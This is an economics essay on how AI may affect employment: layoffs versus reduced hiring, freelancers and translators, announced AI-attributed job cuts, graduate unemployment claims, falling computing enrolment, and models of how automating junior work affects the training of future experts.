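The timing of job losses alone is weak evidence that employers wait for recessions to automate. Suppose technology removes 1% of routine jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1% in each of eight good years and removes 3% in each of two bad ones. Routine employment is then flat in the good years and falls by 4% in each bad one. The whole decline happens in the recession, even though technology removes jobs at the same rate throughout.

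Foote and Ryan, in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that middle-skill jobs had always been more sensitive to the business cycle than other jobs, partly because many of them are in volatile industries. That explains why these jobs disappear in recessions, but not why they stopped coming back. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2015) found that the cyclical behaviour of routine and non-routine jobs changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the next three recessions.

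Evidence from other countries gives less support to Jaimovich and Siu. Graetz and Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found that employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with many routine tasks. If technology caused America's jobless recoveries, it did not have the same effect elsewhere.

Even in the United States, routine jobs can disappear in a recession without extra layoffs. Cortes and colleagues traced much of the long decline in these jobs to fewer people entering them, especially after 2008. Much of the loss in recessions may therefore have come from people being unable to return to routine jobs.

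### Goldman Sachs on the next recession

Goldman's 2026 research puts more weight on layoffs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 22 October note in which the bank's economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3%.

These figures come from the past relationship between productivity and jobs. According to 赵, each 1% gain in productivity from technology was followed by a cumulative rise of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the rate of job loss and a fall of about 0.2 points in the hiring rate. Goldman expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15%, which implies a rise of up to 9 points in the rate of job loss (15 × 0.6) and a fall of about 3 points in the hiring rate (15 × 0.2). The calculation assumes that a 15% gain has 15 times the effect of a 1%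 gain.

Spread over ten years, 9% is small for the whole economy. American employers lay off or discharge about 1% of their staff every month, so Goldman's estimate equals about nine months of ordinary layoffs. The same losses would be much more disruptive if they fell on a few professions within a year or two, and Briggs expects the timing to follow the business cycle. In the 25 occupations, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. If unemployment rose by three points, the average fall would increase from 25% to about 37%, or 8.8% a year. An occupation that loses 8% of its members a year could absorb the 25% fall without layoffs, but not the 37% fall.

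Goldman also found that rising separations contributed more to the decline of these occupations than falling hiring did, which seems to contradict the census and register studies.

| In the 25 occupations | Hiring rate | Separation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of occupations | Fell in 13 | Rose in 19 |
| Average change | −0.7 points | +3.8 points |

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Goldman chose the occupations that technology had hit hardest, where layoffs are most likely. Its separations include resignations, and people may resign because they see no future in their occupation. Hiring rates also understate the fall in recruitment when an occupation is shrinking, as in Tucker's figures. If an occupation shrinks by 25% and its hiring rate drops from 10% to 9.3%, it takes on 30% fewer recruits.

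Goldman forecasts no recession in 2027 and thinks AI will displace more workers in the years after that, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). Its forecasts for jobs have been too pessimistic before. AEI's *The AI jobs bloodbath that keeps getting postponed* quotes an earlier Goldman prediction that exposed industries would lose at least 20,000 jobs a month in 2026. By October, Briggs put employment in the most exposed industries only about 10,000 below its long-run trend over three months, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). The two figures use different baselines, but the effect on employment was clearly much smaller than Goldman had expected.

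A sharp fall in AI spending could also help bring on the recession. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) notes that this spending is supporting the American economy, and Briggs found that hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset the jobs missing from exposed industries. If the spending fell sharply, those construction jobs would disappear just as other employers started looking for savings.

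### When people have nowhere to go

In a recession, an occupation has to shrink faster, and fewer people resign because vacancies are scarce. In the example with unemployment three points higher, the occupation has to shrink by 8.8% a year. If the exit rate falls from 8% to 6%, an employer with 1,000 staff has to lay off about 28 people in the first year instead of eight.

Foote and Ryan found that unemployed middle-skill workers had few attractive or feasible alternatives outside their own kind of work. Professionals could face the same problem if AI reduces hiring in several fields at once.

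Low hiring also makes each layoff more harmful. Goldman Sachs economists made this point in *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* (2025), when layoff announcements were rising. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that people aged 35 and over were the worst affected.

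### When a rival automates first

Suppose two translation agencies each employ 100 people and have the same amount of work. One buys software that halves the labour needed per page. It then cuts its prices and wins all of its rival's customers, so it has twice as much work and still needs 100 people. The other agency closes and lays off all 100 of its staff. Total employment has halved, but all the layoffs were at the agency that did not automate.

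A study of adopters alone would find no job losses here, and comparing adopters with other firms would suggest that automation saves jobs. The Dutch robot study found a milder version of this pattern among industrial firms and their rivals.

Photo processing shows that a firm's reluctance to dismiss people does little to protect jobs once its customers have gone. Digital cameras removed the need to develop film, rather than making film laboratories more efficient. Something similar happened to Chegg, an American company that sold homework help to students. In October 2025 it cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in traffic from Google. A company losing customers that fast has no future savings from which to pay surplus staff.

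### When little of the job is left

Partial automation preserves jobs when cheaper services attract enough new customers, but the less work that remains, the more demand has to grow. The 30% saving in the first example required 43% more output to keep everyone employed, while a 90% saving requires ten times as much output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", which is possible only if customers want ten times as much.

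Late improvements also remove a larger share of the remaining jobs. If output stays constant, reducing the labour needed per unit from 100% to 95% of its original level removes one job in twenty, while reducing it from 10% to 5% removes half of the jobs that remain. At an exit rate of 8% a year, attrition would take more than eight years to halve the workforce.

Few occupations seem to be near this point. AEI cites Anthropic data in which only about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. That share has probably risen, because the data reflect early use and models can now do much longer pieces of work. But people may use AI for tasks that it can't do alone.

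### Work without a job to protect it

A client decides with each order whether to use a freelancer again. The client owes no severance, so it can switch to software as soon as that is slightly cheaper for the quality required. An employer would tolerate some losses to avoid the cost of a dismissal, but a freelancer's client has almost no reason to.

Companies can therefore protect their own staff by bringing outsourced work back in-house, as some firms in Anthropic's interviews had done. A bank that ends a contract with a call centre abroad lays off none of its own staff, but the supplier may lay off hundreds of people. Those people won't appear in the bank's records or in the unemployment figures of the bank's home country.

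Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire by the job. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related work received about 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. The decline appeared within months, long before any salaried profession could have shrunk noticeably through retirement. But online marketplaces cover only some freelance work, and some of these freelancers may have found clients elsewhere.

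### Translators on and off the payroll

The European Commission employs one of the world's largest translation staffs, most of them permanent civil servants. The staff shrank by about 17% in the decade to 2023, to around 2,000 people, mainly because the Commission did not replace everyone who left. That is less than 2% a year. Even if only 4% of the staff left annually, the Commission could have made this reduction by filling slightly more than half of the vacancies.

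Software was only one reason for the reduction. EU institutions had agreed to cut their staff by 5% between 2013 and 2017, and the Commission also sends translation work to outside contractors. The salaried translation staff shrank as people left and fewer were hired, but few translators lost their jobs.

Freelancers got fewer orders and lower rates. In early 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. These figures may overstate the losses, because members who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. They also may not hold for people who translate contracts or manuals, since many of the union's translators work on books.

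Lower rates and lower volume have different effects. A freelancer might translate 2,500 words a day and 400,000 words a year, at 12 cents a word. Her clients then start sending machine drafts to correct, pay 8 cents a word and order 30% fewer words from her. She can correct 5,000 words a day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words a year | 400,000 | 280,000 |
| Days worked | 160 | 56 |
| Income per day worked | $300 | $400 |
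| Yearly income | $48,000 | $22,400 |

The translator earns more per day, but her annual income falls by more than half because she has too little work to fill her time. If she worked 160 days a year, she would earn $64,000, but she would need twice as many words of work as before. If correcting a draft takes as long as translating the text, which can happen with literary or badly drafted material, she also loses a third of her daily income.

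None of this counts as a layoff, and employment figures can look stable while the profession's income collapses.

### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

The American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. It found 112,713 cuts attributed to AI in the first seven months of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which was already twice the number for all of 2025. By the end of November, the total had reached 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These totals imply an average of about 16,100 cuts a month through July and 7,400 a month from August through November.

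| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–July | 112,713 | 16,102 |
| August–September | 7,423 | 3,712 |
| October | 1,265 | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |

The count swings because a few large companies make up much of it. Employers' use of AI cannot have fallen by more than 90% and then recovered within a month.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while all other cuts fell by more than 560,000. Relabelling may explain part of the rise, if employers now attribute to AI some cuts that they would once have explained by restructuring or weak sales.

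Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, since investors are likely to prefer a story about efficiency to one about overhiring or lost customers. But some may avoid mentioning AI because it angers staff and the public. The count also misses posts that employers quietly leave empty.

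American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month, or nearly 18 million in eleven months. Even taken at face value, the cuts attributed to AI equal less than 1% of that total.

### Block and Procter & Gamble

In February, in one of the year's largest layoff announcements, the payments company Block said it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools had changed how a company could be run. Attrition could not have made a cut of this size quickly, because at a turnover of 20% a year, a company that stops hiring needs more than two years to shrink by 40%.

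But Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019. After the cut it was still about 50% larger than before the pandemic, so AI may have given its managers a reason to reverse an expansion they already regretted. The announcement alone cannot show how many of the cut jobs AI had made unnecessary.

Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Spread over four years, that is a cut of 5.4% to 8.5% a year, and the company might achieve it largely by not replacing people who leave. Challenger counts announced reductions regardless of how a company later carries them out.

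This one plan probably accounts for most of November's jump in AI-related cuts. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and cuts announced in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Insurers also announced a record 5,711 cuts, and Allstate is among those planning to use AI to reduce staff. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, and "not just technology companies". AI may be becoming a reason for cuts in more industries, even if the cuts take years to carry out.

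Technology companies still announce the most cuts, 178,450 so far this year. Yet the wider information sector, which includes software and telecoms, has shrunk slowly enough for attrition to cover the decline. Human Resources Director calculates that the sector's output rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while its payrolls fell by 10%, or about 3% a year. Many employers in the sector evidently laid people off while they or their competitors kept hiring others, perhaps because they wanted different skills. Layoffs can therefore happen well before a sector has to shrink faster than attrition allows.

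### Laid-off graduates in California

Unemployment insurance claims are better evidence than announcements because each comes from a person who has lost a job. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted claims by how exposed each claimant's last occupation was to AI. They found no statewide surge up to May 2026. About 30% of claims in 2023–25 came from the most exposed occupations, compared with 28% in 2017–19.

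Graduates were an exception. Monthly claims from workers with a bachelor's degree who had been in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still roughly a quarter above the November 2022 level. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area.

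AI is unlikely to have caused the peak, because few American firms were using it by then and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues find the later claims harder to explain that way, but cannot attribute them to AI without knowing which employers had adopted it.

They also checked whether their method could detect layoffs of this kind. For six large employers that had announced mass layoffs linked to AI, weekly claims rose from about 100 before the layoff date to several hundred, and came disproportionately from exposed occupations. About 58% of those laid off claimed benefits within ten weeks. Large layoffs do show up in the claims data, but the main evidence that AI was responsible came from the employers' explanations.

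The data also leave out many of the people most at risk. Freelancers and gig workers usually cannot claim, and some young people have not worked long enough to qualify. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise among young claimants. This fits the payroll evidence of reduced hiring, but it may partly reflect these eligibility rules.

### Layoffs compared with reduced hiring

Across the United States, layoffs are not replacing reduced hiring. In September 2026, employers laid off or discharged 1% of their staff and had a hiring rate of only 3.4%. In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record. Unemployment has not risen faster in exposed work either. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, found that since 2022 it had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among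 the least exposed.

The Californian figures suggest that there have been some additional layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs that are not apparent in the national data, but they give no sign of acceleration. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows that claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 1.3% in October, which is within the normal range. Hiring plans recorded by Challenger are up 36% this year, although from a low level. Most of the evidence therefore still suggests that American employers adjust mainly by hiring less, though the US has not yet had a recession since AI came into wide use.

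## The people who do not get in and the supply of future experts

When employers cut hiring instead of staff, most of the harm falls on people who never join the profession. The profession may also have fewer experts later, because some of the beginners employers turn away would have become experts.

### What a bad start costs

The closest evidence on missed entry comes from people who graduated during a recession. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reviews studies that compare them with people who graduated when and where unemployment was lower. In a typical recession, new college graduates earn about 10% less at first, and the gap closes over roughly ten years. If it shrinks by one percentage point a year, the total loss is about 55% of one year's pay. High school graduates lose about twice as much, and their losses last longer.

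Most of the lasting loss comes from lower wages, since the effect on employment disappears after four or five years. People who graduate in a recession tend to start at smaller, lower-paying firms, then catch up partly by moving to better ones. Some effects return later in life. *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2023) reports fewer marriages, fewer children and higher mortality in middle age.

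When a profession stops recruiting, it may do less harm than a recession if other fields are still hiring, as they were for young women who could no longer become telephone operators. But recessions end, while a profession that has shrunk permanently may never have room for everyone who trained for it. Even a temporary slump can shut people out of a profession permanently. Von Wachter describes research by Paul Oyer, which found that Stanford business graduates who finished in a weak market were much less likely to go into investment banking, and that PhD economists were less likely to get academic jobs. Both effects were permanent. In Japan, most graduates find regular jobs at career fairs at the end of university. Those who miss out cannot return to the fairs and often spend years in unstable or part-time work.

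A small permanent loss of earnings can exceed the cost of graduating in a recession. Someone who earns 2% less throughout a 40-year career loses 80% of a year's pay.

### Why the figures miss them

American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so someone who trained as a programmer but never worked as one does not count as an unemployed programmer. Suppose 300 graduates fail to get into their profession, and 200 take other jobs, 70 continue studying and 30 look for work. Total unemployment rises by 30, but the profession's unemployment does not change.

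Unemployment insurance does not cover them either, because people usually need a record of recent work to qualify. Von Wachter reports that when young people without a college education enter a weak labour market, more of them receive food assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), but the number receiving unemployment benefits does not rise.

It is also unclear where the missing entrants have gone. In the American payroll records, growth in less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of the jobs young people lost in exposed ones, but the published comparison does not show whether the same people moved. Ide (2026) notes in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that no data yet show where displaced juniors end up. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller, less prestigious firms that used to struggle to attract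 them.

Few of them seem to have gone to graduate school instead. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows enrolment in master's programmes down 3.7% from a year earlier. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that new full-time enrolment in American science, engineering and health graduate programmes had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025. These totals include students from abroad, so they could fall even if more Americans were enrolling. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also points to cost and new limits on federal graduate loans. Some people may want to wait out the weak job market in graduate school but be unable to afford it.

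### Students react years late

Students choose a subject partly by the jobs available when they enrol, years before they look for work as graduates. Americans who finished a four-year degree in spring 2026 typically started in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. This delay can make a profession swing between too many graduates and too few, a pattern economists call a cobweb cycle.

The profession that shrinks from 100,000 people to 77,000 used to hire 8,000 beginners a year. During the five years of shrinking, it hires between 2,359 and 2,907 a year. In year 6, it has reached its new size and must replace everyone who leaves, so it needs 6,160 recruits. Suppose that training takes four years, that each year as many students start training as there are posts open to beginners, and that posts employers cannot fill stay open.

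| Year | New graduates | Posts open to beginners | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,907 | Surplus of 5,093 graduates |
| 5 | 2,907 | 2,359 | Surplus of 548 |
| 6 | 2,759 | 6,160 | Shortage of 3,401 |
| 9 | 2,359 | 15,186 | Shortage of 12,827 |
| 12 | 12,296 | 13,270 | Shortage of 974 |
| 14 | 17,961 | 6,160 | Surplus of 11,801 |

Hiring recovers in year 6, but that year's graduates enrolled in year 2, when there were few jobs. Vacancies then build up and attract far more students than the profession needs in the long run.

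Real swings are probably smaller, because some students look further ahead and employers can recruit people from other occupations. Nearly 22,000 graduates failed to get in during the first five years. They could fill every gap in the next four years if employers accepted people who had spent years doing something else. Oyer's results and the Japanese evidence suggest that many would not get another chance to enter the profession.

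The example also assumes that automation stops after saving 30% of the labour. If software keeps taking over more of the work, hiring may never recover, and the students who stayed away will have chosen well.

### Computing students are already leaving

Enrolment in computing is now falling fast. The table shows the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's preliminary figures for autumn 2026, compared with a year earlier. Total enrolment hardly changed (+0.2%).

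| | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information science | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |
| Health | +6.2% | +4.3% | +2.0% |

The decline at four-year colleges has steepened since spring 2026, when Fortune (2026) put it at 8.4%. Computer science enrolment at the University of California fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, the first declines there since the dot-com crash (Loizos, 2026, *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)*).

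The number of new students may have fallen much more than total enrolment. If a four-year programme has 100 students in each year and only 50 new ones arrive, the intake halves but total enrolment drops by 12.5%. Existing students switching to other subjects also lowers total enrolment, though, so the fall in new students could be smaller than an estimate made this way.

Some students have moved to related subjects. By autumn 2025, nearly 80,000 students were enrolled in data science and data analytics, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Counting only computer science degrees therefore exaggerates the future shortage of people who can do technical work. Most of the decline in graduates will not come until around 2029 or 2030, so for the next few years large graduating classes will still compete for few entry-level jobs.

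### Learning beside an expert

A shortage of graduates can correct itself within a few years, but training an experienced professional takes much longer. In Ide's model, first published in 2025, automating beginners' work could reduce expertise even if every beginner still finds a job.

1. People work first as novices and then as experts. Each expert needs a fixed number of routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by novices.
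2. A novice picks up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert, and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.
3. Each working expert trains more than one novice. The least skilled experts find no work that pays, so the skills of the best spread and output grows from one generation to the next.
4. New software takes over some of the novices' tasks. Output rises immediately, because the machines are more productive and the novices who are no longer needed go to work for less skilled experts.
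5. Those novices learn less than they would have from the best experts, and later they pass on less to their own novices.

In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(novices per expert)^θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth per generation then falls from about 30% to 10%. Output is 68% higher at first than it would have been without the new software, but the lead shrinks to 41% after one generation and 19% after two. After three generations it has gone, and after four output is 16% lower. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

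Experts do not take this loss into account because novices cannot pay them to. Training under a top lawyer might be worth a great deal over a career, but a new graduate has no money and would struggle to borrow it, since a bank cannot repossess legal judgement. The most a novice can offer is to work for nothing. An expert who replaces a novice with software therefore counts the immediate saving but ignores much of what that novice, and the novice's own future trainees, would have gained. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to future generations.

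The result reverses if automation lets the best experts take on enough extra work. Suppose an expert runs one project with four novices, and software reduces the need to three per project. If the software also saves her enough time to run one and a half projects, she trains 4.5 novices instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but that evidence measures how many juniors firms employ, not who teaches them.

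The idea that early colleagues matter has better support. Ide cites research at a large American company where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who started at lower-ranked institutions because the job market was weak were less productive researchers years later.

### Paying for training with routine work

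Ide's main case assumes there are enough places for all beginners. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, study when offering a place stops being profitable for an employer.

Employers hesitate to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Suppose training a lawyer costs a firm $100,000, a trained lawyer later earns her employer an extra $150,000, and half of all trainees leave as soon as they are trained. The firm gets back an average of $75,000 per trainee, so it loses money, even though the training is worth more than it costs. If each trainee also does $40,000 worth of routine work, the net cost falls to $60,000 and the firm comes out ahead. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of law firms that bill first-year associates at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. If AI does that work, trainees can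 no longer use it to offset the cost of their training.

AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and makes advanced trainees more valuable to the firm. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this "a race between the two". According to Garicano and Rayo, training is at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

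A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. The firm keeps everything trainees produce, but they can leave at any time and earn what their skills are worth. If full training makes someone worth *X* a year and the interest rate is *r*, a trainee with *s* years to go will stay only if her present skills are worth no more than *Xe*^(−*rs*) a year. Otherwise she would do better to leave now. The firm therefore teaches slowly, and over *T* years its profit in today's money is

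*T* × *X* × *e*^(−*rT*).

This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, and the trainee then starts with skills worth *X*/*e*.

At an interest rate of 10%, the best length of training is ten years. A lawyer who will be worth $300,000 a year starts out worth about $110,000, after some quick initial teaching. If AI can replace only people worth less than $80,000, this doesn't change. If it can replace anyone worth less than $200,000, training has to start at that level and lasts only about four years, so the firm has less time to profit from it. But if AI also raises a fully trained lawyer's output to $600,000, three times the starting level, the ten-year arrangement works again.

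A profession can also lose future experts without such an obstacle to paying for training. In the model in *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Suppose people earn $4,000 a year less in the first half of their careers and $4,400 a year more in the second. Someone who values later income at two-thirds of current income is about $1,070 worse off for each year of the first half, so fewer people choose the career. When automation saves employers little, this drop in entrants can reduce the economy's long-run output.

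Asriyan and colleagues found evidence for this in American industries that adopted robots. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged more, and pay rose more steeply with age. Declining occupations show similar ageing in the census, but the effects of industrial robots may be a poor guide to professional work.

### Will there be too few experts?

AI might replace some of the teaching that beginners lose. Ide considers whether it could give them many examples and guidance whenever they need it. In one study Ide cites, customer-support agents resolved 15% more problems when they had AI suggestions. This shows that the agents did better with the tool, but not that they learned something they could use without it.

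The evidence on learning is less encouraging, but it is thin. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight computing students or recent graduates and six experienced software engineers in South Korea. They concluded that senior engineers now use AI for small bug fixes and other tasks that once went to beginners, who lose the practice. They also describe an earlier study in which AI helped some novice programmers, while those who struggled often overestimated how well they had done. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own contacts, and none of the students or graduates had started work, so the interviews cannot measure how much skill new employees lose.

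The profession may also need fewer experts. In the worked example, it needs 23% fewer people, but a stable profession of that reduced size, 77,000, would hire 30,800 beginners over five years, and this one hires only about 13,100. Fifteen years later, the group that should be supplying senior staff is less than half its normal size. Employers could promote younger people sooner or keep older ones longer. AI may also have taken over much of the senior work by then. The German managers surveyed in 2026 already expected it to reduce hiring of experienced staff. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a shortage of experts in the 2040s is far from certain, but a profession that stops training people now could not quickly produce experts if it turned out to need them.

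Employers could also create new work for beginners. Ide gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts new tasks such as preparing data and checking formulas. Some routine work teaches beginners little, so automating it need not harm their training. American hospitals added radiology training posts even as software became able to read scans, but the number of scans was growing, and public funding pays for part of doctors' training. A law firm has less reason to keep a trainee whose work no longer covers their cost.

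Governments could subsidise training places with good teachers, or trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify. The second option makes newcomers pay for the training that their routine work used to fund, and it works only if they cannot leave for a better-paid job. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, any policy that prevents the fall in output makes somebody worse off. Experienced workers, for instance, would lose some of the rise in senior pay, which they receive without having accepted lower pay as juniors.
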